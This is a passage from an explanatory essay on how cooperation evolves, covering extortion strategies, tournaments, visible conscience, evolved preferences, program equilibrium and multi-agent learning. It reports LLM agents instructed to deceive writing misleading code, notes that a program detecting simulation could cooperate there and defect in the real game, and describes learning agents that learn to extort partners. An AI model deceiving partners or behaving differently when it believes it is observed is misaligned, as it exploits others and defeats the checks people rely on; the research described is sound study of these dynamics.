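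A generous strategy with the same factor always cooperates after mutual cooperation and after exploiting its opponent. It cooperates with probability 2/11 after being exploited and 4/11 after mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector it averages 9/13 (about 0.69) per round. The defector averages 29/13 (about 2.23), less than the 3 it would have averaged by always cooperating.

When extortionate strategies also have to play each other, they threaten cooperation less than they first seemed to. Solving the two equations together gives the following averages for the row player.

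| | Against the extortioner | Against the generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous player | 1.5 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player 2.5 to 1.5. But against any opponent, it scores half a point less than a generous player would. If everyone plays everyone else, generous players score more on average in any population larger than four. In smaller groups, lowering a rival's score can help more than raising one's own, and with only two players the extortioner always wins.

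Stewart and Plotkin found the same pattern much more generally. According to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), extortioners succeed only in very small populations, and selection replaces them with generous players, who can resist extortioners. Generous strategies also did well when Knight and colleagues combined the strategies from Axelrod's second tournament with those from Stewart and Plotkin's own tournament. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, generous tit for tat third and ordinary tit for tat fourth.

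Extortion may even help cooperation to get started. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, modelled populations whose strategies change by small steps. In large populations, extortioners appeared temporarily and helped to move the population from selfishness to compliance, in which players never earn more than their partners. Extortioners can do this because, unlike unconditional defectors, they reward opponents for cooperating. But more altruistic players could then replace the compliant ones, and defectors could exploit the altruists.

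Experiments with people are less clear. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous players. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, even though this lowered their own earnings. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reported the opposite result and suggested that the earlier volunteers might have given in if they had had more chance to learn. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reported that extortion also held out against punishment when experimenters paid extra for competitiveness. This fits the arithmetic for small groups, where it also helps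 to finish ahead of one's opponent.

### Cycles and larger tournaments

In a 2018 article, *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen argued that some sequence of mutations leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated game. The first mutation is neutral, so it can spread by drift, and the next one gains an advantage from the change. Cooperation should therefore come and go. When they simulated populations with no fixed list of strategies, the populations kept moving between equilibria with more and less cooperation.

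They also argued that making the players cleverer might have little effect on these cycles. Cleverer players can use more complicated strategies, but these also contain rarely used instructions, and mutants can differ in those instructions without doing any worse. The kinds and frequency of mutations may affect the average level of cooperation more than cleverness does. Collapse is therefore hard to rule out, but it need not be frequent. A population might remain cooperative for thousands of generations between collapses, and recover afterwards.

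Researchers have greatly enlarged the list of strategies. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used algorithms that repeatedly altered strategies and kept the versions that scored best against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against all of these opponents. Language models can now write strategies too.

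In their largest tournament, Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's 63 programs with 209 newer ones. Algorithms had trained 11 of the top 16. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result for any entry from 1980, so tit for tat finished lower. With only one to four new strategies added to the original field, however, tit for tat was still the most likely winner. It did better among programs that people had written with tit for tat in mind than among others. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every setting.

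The winners of the largest tournament cooperated strongly with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents that couldn't punish them. The best of them cooperated in 76% of rounds, compared with 92% for tit for tat in the reconstructed contest. Their training rewarded only points, so nothing in it discouraged exploitation. Harrington, a program that also exploited weak opponents in 1980, died out once those opponents had gone. A single tournament can't show whether the new winners would also die out, because weak programs stay in the field however badly they score.

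In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) pitted 164 strategies against one another in pairs, in populations where higher scorers left more copies and each new copy replaced an existing player. Strategies with long memories did better than many that excel in two-player contests, so memory can be an advantage in a population even though it is no defence against an extortioner. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a sequence of opening moves by which copies recognised each other, so that they could cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. However, a mutant that imitated the handshake could gain their cooperation and then defect.

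## Agents that can read each other's motives or code

In a tournament, players know only one another's past moves. A player who cooperates out of concern for others looks the same as one who cooperates to earn points, so selection cannot favour the first over the second. People usually know more about each other, because they watch faces, hear gossip and remember what others did when they thought they were alone. If people can detect someone's kind motive and treat her differently because of it, the motive itself can affect how well she does.

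### Why a visible conscience can pay

Suppose Ann can lend her savings to Ben, whom she will never meet again. If she keeps the money, they each get 1 point. If she lends it and he repays her, they each get 3. If he runs off with it, he gets 5 and she gets 0. A selfish Ben would run off with the money, and Ann knows this, so she doesn't lend it. Promising to repay doesn't help him, because a borrower who planned to run off would make the same promise.

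Now suppose Ben would feel so guilty about stealing that he would rather repay, and Ann can see this. She lends the money and both earn 3. Ben earns 2 points less than he would by stealing, but without his guilt Ann would never have lent him the money. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, made this point about blushing. A blush may expose a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need trust.

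The economist Robert Frank extended the argument in his 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain from it, while anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. Guilt therefore makes promises credible, and anger does the same for threats.

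A review in The New York Review of Books described the apparent paradox that people seem to do better for themselves by not being calculating and selfish. The paradox goes away if people really feel guilt when they are tempted. Someone who only pretends to have a conscience, because honest people get better offers, will take the money when he can.

*Emotions as strategic signals*, a critique of Frank's theory, argues that the theory depends on an idea of the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier thought it rational to become someone who cooperates with other cooperators, and to keep cooperating even when defection would earn more. A common objection is that someone who is still free to choose will defect, while someone whose guilt outweighs the gain is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. This objection seems weaker against the evolutionary version of Frank's argument. Ben doesn't have to reason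 his way into honesty, because he may have inherited a sense of guilt or learned it as a child.

The guilt can also be part of genuine concern for Ann, even if such feelings spread because they were profitable. But they were profitable only because Ann could refuse to lend. A man who felt guilty about cheating lenders but not orphans would earn just as much, unless lenders judged him by how he treated orphans. They might well do so, since how he treats people who cannot retaliate is good evidence of how he will treat lenders. Kindness to the helpless could then be profitable, as long as people whose cooperation he needed knew about it.

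### Preferences that evolve

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach to modelling this. People choose according to their preferences, and their choices earn them points. Preferences that earn more points spread, even if the people who hold them want something other than points.

An altruist who values a point for her partner at 0.7 of a point for herself will always cooperate in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. If nobody can see her preferences and she meets partners at random, her type dies out. Making her preferences visible does not help her on its own, because a selfish partner who knows she will cooperate still earns more by defecting.

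Altruists do better when people can choose their partners. Suppose an altruist values each point her partner earns at 0.7 of a point of her own. With a fellow altruist she earns 3 points and values his 3 at 2.1, for a total of 5.1. With a selfish partner she earns nothing and values his 5 points at 3.5. She therefore prefers the altruist, and he prefers her for the same reason. The altruists pair off and earn 3 points each, while the selfish players are left with each other and earn 1 each.

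She could also survive without choosing her partners if she cared about a partner's points only when she could see that he cared about hers. She would then cooperate with her own type and defect against everyone else. But she would be less kind, because she would no longer care about anyone who didn't care about her.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how visible such preferences need to be. When nobody can see anyone else's preferences and people meet at random, only Nash equilibria of the game in points can be stable, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. But even rare glimpses of another person's preferences could change this result. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this depends on how reliable the glimpses are. If they carry almost no information, the Nash equilibria stay stable however frequent the glimpses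 are.

Reliable recognition matters in a population of defectors. Suppose a few newcomers cooperate only when they recognise each other. If they never make mistakes, they earn 3 points when they recognise each other and 1 the rest of the time, so they do better than the defectors. But each time they mistake a defector for one of themselves, they earn 0 instead of 1. Since nearly everyone they meet is a defector, these losses soon outweigh the gains.

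### Mimics and the cost of spotting them

Judging character also takes time and effort. Suppose a cooperator can give up k points to inspect possible partners and be sure of finding another cooperator. She earns 3 − k if she inspects and an average of 3a if she takes a partner at random, where a is the share of cooperators in the population. Inspecting is worthwhile only when a is below 1 − k/3.

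With k = 0.6, this threshold is 80%. Below it, cooperators inspect and earn 2.4 points each, while defectors can pair only with each other and earn 1, so cooperators become more common. Above it, cooperators stop inspecting, and defectors exploit them until the cooperators' share falls back to 80%. Doubling k, the number of points a cooperator gives up to inspect, raises the share of defectors from 20% to 40%. If k is more than 2, cooperators who inspect earn less than defectors do among themselves, and cooperation collapses.

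Frank's theory implies the same. According to Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, defectors would die out if each had a letter D on his forehead, and they are more common when character is harder to judge.

Defectors may also learn to look trustworthy. Biologists call a visible mark that altruists use to recognise each other a "green beard". But a mutant might grow the beard without the altruism, just as a defector could imitate a program's handshake. When such mimics are rare, they spread faster than honest cooperators unless faking lowers their payoff by more than 2 points.

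A blush may be harder to fake than an arbitrary marker such as a green beard. If the same emotion causes both the blush and the reluctance to cheat, a mutation that removed the reluctance would remove the blush too. But the connection would have to be tight, because selection would favour anyone who could feel tempted without showing it, and some people do lie convincingly.

In experiments, people who had met face to face and could make promises predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance. Some researchers took this as support for the green-beard theory. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher disagreed in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) because the selfish players still earned more than the conditional cooperators, so selection would favour selfishness.

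Judging others better than chance may not be enough for cooperators to do as well as defectors. Suppose half the population cooperates with anyone they judge to be a cooperator, and the other half always defects. If the cooperators judge correctly 60% of the time, they average 1.52 points and the defectors average 1.8. The cooperators need to be right about 68% of the time to do equally well.

Frank replied in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005). He had proposed that economists may assume that people have unselfish tastes only if they can plausibly show that such tastes don't put people at a disadvantage in competing for resources. By that standard, cooperators' earnings matter more than how well they guess. Experiments may underestimate those earnings, though, because outside the laboratory people often choose friends and business partners after knowing them for years.

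### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

Kind people don't need to recognise each other if they tend to meet anyway. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) studied what happens when nobody can see anyone else's preferences but pairing is not entirely random. They measured assortment as the chance that a person with given preferences meets someone who shares them, minus the chance that a person without those preferences meets someone who has them. This difference is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

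They found that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and a particular kind of morality. Let π(x, y) be the points a person earns by doing x when her partner does y. A person whom they call *Homo moralis* chooses x to maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first part is what she will actually earn. The second is what she would earn if her partner acted as she does, so it is the answer to "what if everyone did this?" The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the second part.

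Suppose helping costs the helper c and gives the other person b, and let B be what she receives from her partner. If she helps, the first part is (1 − κ)(B − c) and the second is κ(b − c), which add up to (1 − κ)B + κb − c. If she doesn't help, the first part is (1 − κ)B and the second is 0. The difference is κb − c, so she helps if κb is at least c, whatever her partner does. With b = 3 and c = 1, she helps if κ is at least one-third.

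The value of κ should equal the degree of assortment, which we can call σ. If a few helpers join a population where nobody else helps, each pays c and has a chance σ of meeting another helper. She earns σb − c on average while everyone else earns 0, so helpers spread if σb exceeds c. If a few people who never help join a population of helpers, they earn (1 − σ)b while the helpers earn b − c, so the newcomers spread only if σb is less than c. A person with κ = σ therefore helps exactly when rare non-helpers cannot spread among helpers.

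Too much morality is as unstable as too little. If σ is 0.2 and everyone has κ = 0.9, they all help and earn 2 points each, but a rare person who never helps earns 2.4.

Alger and Weibull also calculated the degree of assortment in several settings. The last column of the table below shows the rule's result for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Who meets whom | Degree of assortment | Do they help? |
|---|---|---|
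| Full siblings who take after their parents | 0.5 | Yes |
| Full siblings who each adopt a parent's values with 80% probability, and a random adult's otherwise | 0.32 | No |
| Half-siblings who take after their parents | 0.25 | No |
| Hunting partners, when 40% of young men move to another community | 0.6 | Yes |
| People matched at random | 0 | No |

For genetic relatives this is Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping when the recipient's gain, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Alger and Weibull extended it to learned values and to choices more complicated than whether to help. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula implies that people with κ up to one-quarter always defect, siblings with κ = 0.5 cooperate two-thirds of the time, and people with κ of at least two-thirds always cooperate.

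*Homo moralis* is not quite kind in the sense used here, because she does not consider the other person's welfare in her reasoning. In the helping game, an altruist who gives the same weight to her partner's points behaves identically, so selection there cannot favor one motive over the other, but the two behave differently in other games.

Alger and Weibull describe such a case, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. In their example, everyone in a country always chooses option A and earns half a point per meeting. If one person chooses A and the other chooses B, the first earns 2 points and the second earns 1. Two people who both choose B earn nothing. A visitor with κ = 1 ignores what the locals do and picks the mixture that would be best if everyone used it, which is A 60% of the time. A local who meets her earns 1.1 points on average. A fully altruistic or completely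 selfish visitor would always choose B, giving the local 2 points.

If the same person deals with relatives at home and random strangers in a market, the theory predicts that selection will make her moral at home and selfish in the market. The theorem assumes that the two people interacting are in similar positions, or at least that neither knows in advance who will be rich and who will be poor. Alger and Weibull leave open what happens between people in a fixed hierarchy, which is the situation of a strong agent that knows it will always be strong.

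### Programs that accept only their own copies

Computer programs could be much easier to read than faces. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz modeled the extreme case, in which programs can read each other completely. Each player submits a program to play a one-round game, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The two programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

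*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that Tennenholtz proposed for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game lasts only one round.

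This arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two honest programmers who wrote the same idea in different code would get 1 point each.

### Cooperation by proof

A better program would look at what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

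When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, breaks the deadlock. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy".

1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
2. The logical system can prove step 1 just by examining FairBot's code. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
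3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and both cooperate.

Unconditional defectors can't exploit FairBot, because a sound logical system has no proof that a defector will cooperate. The original argument assumed unlimited time to search for proofs, but Andrew Critch extended it to programs with limited time in his 2016 paper on Löb's theorem.

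FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but it defects against unconditional cooperators, which never retaliate, and takes 5 points from them. Here, reading the opponent's code more thoroughly leads to worse treatment of harmless programs. Researchers are still studying how to avoid cooperating with unconditional cooperators, which Oesterheld discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

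It may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025).

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld solved this by adding chance. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

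When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chance of going more than n levels deep is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the process ends with probability 1. It takes 1/ε levels on average. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 levels and the chance of needing more than 100 is below 1%. The innermost program cooperates without simulating its opponent, the one above it copies that move, and so on up to the real game, where both cooperate.

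Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. The program cooperates with a constant defector only when it acts without checking what its opponent does, which happens with probability ε. The defector therefore earns 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε, on average. It would earn 3 by always cooperating, so it gains nothing from defecting if ε is at most 1/2.

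An opponent that defects only occasionally is more dangerous. With ε = 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times in six gets the program to cooperate 90% of the time and earns about 3.02. ε has to be at most one-third to remove every reason to defect, which is also the limit on forgiveness for generous tit for tat.

The table shows what each program does against four opponents.

| | Its own copy | A copy with an added comment | An unconditional cooperator | An unconditional defector |
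|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

Players don't all have to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, shows that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other.

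Simulation becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program simulates two others, and each of those simulations may start two more. The number of simulations can grow without end unless ε is at least 1/2. Cooper and colleagues found that simulation-based programs can support many more equilibria if they all have the same random numbers, because they can then stop at the same level.

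Even a selfish programmer could write any of these programs. One who expects to play against FairBot does best to submit a program that cooperates with it. Readable code can make a promise to cooperate credible even if no guilt, sympathy or other motive backs it.

### Honest disclosure, bargaining and unequal readers

These results assume that the program a player shows is the one that plays. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* suggests that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible to each other. But legible code is of little use if its owner can swap it at the last moment. Simulation has a further weakness, because a program that can tell when it is being simulated can cooperate in the simulation, then defect in the real game and earn 5 points.

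Even perfectly honest players have too many possible agreements to choose from. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games like the one for repeated games, so readable code can support unequal bargains as well as fair ones. One player might submit a program that defects half the time if the other program always cooperates, and defects all the time otherwise. If both players submit such programs, both programs always defect and each player earns 1. The players can see each other's demands in the code, but that doesn't settle who should yield, and whoever can commit first has an advantage.

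Players may also differ in how well they can read each other's code. Suppose a powerful agent understands a weaker one completely, but the weaker one can't understand the powerful one's code at all. A weak FairBot would find no proof that the powerful agent will cooperate, so it would defect, leaving both with 1 point. The powerful agent would have a reason to make itself easier to understand, since it could earn 3 points if they both cooperated. It would not have this reason if the weaker agent had nothing it needed.

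### Language models that write the programs

Language models can now write and read programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

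These scores are well above the 68% that conditional cooperators needed in the earlier example, but the models only had to predict how a program would treat a harmless partner, not how it would treat the models themselves.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and agents could rewrite their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's previous program.

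Only the deceptive agents often wrote code designed mainly to mislead, according to another model that acted as judge. This didn't gain them much. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many. However, each agent always had to play the program it revealed, so deceivers could not use the simplest trick of showing one program and running another.

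Transparency also seems to have mattered less than the theory suggests. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards shorter programs that responded to past moves, much like tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that the models may have learned these strategies from their training data.

Finally, the researchers put the average scores into the replicator dynamics to see which type of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one of that colour. In this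 game, agents that simply maximised their own score took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents may have done better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game requires players to reason about space and time.

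## Machines that learn in social dilemmas

The training data of the language models that wrote programs resembling tit for tat may have included the strategy. A program that starts with no information about the game gives a cleaner test of whether learning alone leads to cooperation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions without being told which are right, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that brought more reward become more likely.

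### Why independent learners defect

The simplest way to train two such programs together is to have each one treat the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Researchers call programs trained this way independent or naive learners.

Suppose a learner's partner cooperates with probability a after the learner cooperates, and with probability b after the learner defects. Over a long game, always cooperating earns the learner 3a points per round, and always defecting earns 1 + 4b. Cooperating earns more against tit for tat, where a is 1 and b is 0. But an untrained partner doesn't play tit for tat. If a and b are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, always cooperating earns more in only one case in six. Both learners therefore tend to drift towards defection, and as each defects more, the other has even less to gain by cooperating.

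Naive training can push machines towards defection in social dilemmas. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) traces the first demonstration of this to a 1996 experiment. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem in language models.

### Gathering apples and hunting in packs

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, since each is a single move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when agents also have to learn how to cooperate and defect. They trained pairs of independent learners, each controlled by a small neural network, in two video games.

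In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a while, and each apple is worth 1 point. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a time. Hitting the rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful.

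In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are nearby. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

The researchers then made the networks larger, which they interpreted as giving the agents more cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which behaviour was harder in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so agents with smaller networks were more peaceful partly because they were worse at attacking. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than catching prey alone, so the extra capacity helped agents work together.

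Caring more about the future also made agents defect more readily in both games. Axelrod's tournaments might lead us to expect the opposite, but defection there led to later retaliation, while in Gathering it let an agent collect apples that its absent rival could not take. The results show that greater ability can make agents either more or less cooperative, but these were tiny networks in two simple games, so we can't conclude which effect is more common.

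### Taking the other player's learning into account

An independent learner ignores the fact that its partner is learning from it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes this into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be numbers that control how the two players behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards they can expect. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁. LOLA adds a second term:

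change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

Here δ and η set the size of each player's learning steps, and ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is the rate at which V₁ rises with θ₁. The last factor measures how a change in player 1's behaviour alters the direction in which player 2 learns. The factor before it measures how much player 1 gains when player 2 changes. Real agents have many numbers like θ₁, but the rule works the same way.

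An example shows why the extra term matters. Player 1 has one parameter, its responsiveness r. It cooperates with probability (1 + r)/2 after player 2 cooperates and (1 − r)/2 after player 2 defects. At r = 0 it ignores player 2, and at r = 1 it copies player 2's last move. Player 2 starts by cooperating half the time.

If player 1 raises its responsiveness, r, its own score doesn't change at first, because it rewards and punishes player 2 equally often. A naive learner therefore has no reason to raise r. But r affects what player 2 learns. Player 2's average score changes by 3.5r − 1.5 per unit increase in its chance of cooperating. At r = 0 this is negative, so player 2 learns to defect. Once r is above about 0.43 it is positive, so player 2 starts learning to cooperate. Starting from r = 0, LOLA's second term is 3.5 × 3.5 × δη, which is positive, so player 1 becomes more responsive.

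Foerster and colleagues trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation meant one year in prison each and mutual defection meant two. In 50 training runs with exact calculations, naive learners ended up defecting and served about two years per round. Pairs of LOLA agents, which take into account how their opponent will learn, came to play tit for tat. LOLA also had the highest average score in a tournament against other learning methods, and a more elaborate version that tried to exploit it gained nothing extra.

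One weakness of LOLA is that the basic version needs access to the other player's settings, although Foerster and colleagues built another that estimates them from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, LOLA also often fails to learn reciprocity when neural networks control the players.

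### The same method can teach extortion

LOLA agents maximize only their own reward. They teach their partners to cooperate because cooperation increases that reward, and nothing in the method makes them share the gain fairly.

In the example above, player 1 doesn't need to copy player 2 exactly. At r = 0.6, it cooperates 80% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after defection, which is just enough for player 2 to keep learning until it always cooperates. Player 1 then averages 3.4 points per round and player 2 averages 2.4. If player 1 raised r to 1, both would earn 3. So player 1 does best by being only as fair as it must be, much like Press and Dyson's extortioners. Player 2 still learns to cooperate because it would earn even less by defecting.

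Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found this in practice in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their agents play many games in a row with a partner that learns between games, and they update only at the end of the series. This lets them discover how their actions affect the partner's learning without seeing its settings or knowing its learning rule. Against naive learners, these learning-aware agents became extortionate, first coaxing their partners into cooperating and then exploiting them towards the end of the series.

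But when two agents that had learned extortion played each other, they became cooperative. Each was trying to make the other cooperate more, and neither was easy to exploit.

The same study explains why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but tried to extort each other and both earned little when they looked many steps ahead. An agent that looks a few steps ahead imagines a partner that still resembles the real one, which is hard to exploit. If it looks much further ahead, it wrongly imagines a partner that has had time to give in, so it tries extortion.

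*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) found that language-model agents could also use the same shaping method to exploit a partner or to help both players coordinate, depending on the game.

### Cooperation that depends on having someone to exploit

Meulemans and colleagues then trained learning-aware agents in groups. When the groups also contained naive learners, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another, even if they had started as unconditional defectors. Without naive learners, they were stuck in mutual defection. They needed to play against both kinds of agent to learn to cooperate. Playing against naive learners taught them that their actions could change a partner's behaviour, and playing against each other taught them that extortion didn't work on everyone. Two rival training methods left the whole group defecting, even with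 naive learners present.

The researchers repeated the test in a game where two players pick apples, which grow faster if somebody cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather let the other clean, and each can zap the other to freeze it for a while. The learning-aware agents zapped each other less than agents trained by other methods did, and they divided the cleaning more fairly. When paired with naive learners, the learning-aware agents got their partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods, so they were better off being exploited than they would have been in conflict.

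In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that much of this machinery was unnecessary. They trained agents that remember everything that has happened in the current game. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies that responded only to the previous round, with probabilities chosen at random. Each game lasted 100 rounds. The agents weren't told whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from their partner's moves and adapt during the game.

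The learners came to cooperate with each other in tests with ten random starting points. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time. The learners fell into mutual defection when there were no fixed strategies to play against, and also when the researchers told them at the start who their partner was. An agent that has to discover whom it is playing must respond to its partner's behaviour, which gives the partner a way to influence it. An agent that already knows can play one way against fixed strategies and another against fellow learners, without needing to adapt. This result contrasts with the theory of readable programs, in which more information about a partner made cooperation possible.

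Adapting during a game also made agents vulnerable to extortion. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. In a game where mutual cooperation earned 1 point per round and mutual defection 0, the new agent earned about 0.9 with one training method and about 1.25 with another, both times by taking an unfair share. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, but with the second method some pairs later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

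None of this makes the agents kind. They cooperated with partners who could respond, but during training they defected heavily once they had identified a partner as playing a fixed strategy unlike tit for tat. That would include a partner who always cooperates.

### New and hostile partners

Agents that trained together may have learned habits that work only with each other, so a harder test is to pair them with strangers. Duque and colleagues did this with advantage alignment, a simpler method of shaping a partner. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage alignment uses this sum instead:

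A₁ + βγ × (the agent's past advantages) × A₂

A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets how strongly the agent tries to shape the partner, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Older advantages count for less in the bracket. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and sharing something would take 0.5 points from the agent and give its partner 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the formula gives −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, so sharing becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, it gives −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so sharing becomes less likely. The agent learns to help partners when things have gone well for it and to hurt them when things have gone badly, which is consistent with it ending up playing something close to tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

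Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a version of the Coin Game, which the language models' programs had played too. After training, they froze the agents and matched them with agents trained by several other methods and with simple strategies. Defectors could not exploit the trained agents, which cooperated with agents trained the same way. They also cooperated with unconditional cooperators, although they could have earned more by taking their coins. This is probably because the method assumes that every partner responds to how it is treated, which is false of unconditional cooperators.

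The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that overharvested. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the game scores 1, the advantage-alignment agents averaged 1.63 and no other method scored above 0.94, so the trained agents kept their restraint even alongside the two that overharvested. The researchers picked the best of ten trained agents, following the rules of an earlier contest, so a typical one might do worse.

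### Putting the partner's welfare into the reward

Designers can also try to make an agent care directly about its partner by adding a fraction w of the partner's reward to its own. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma for an agent with w = 1, which values its partner's points as much as its own. The first number in each cell is the points the agent earns, and the second is the reward it learns from.

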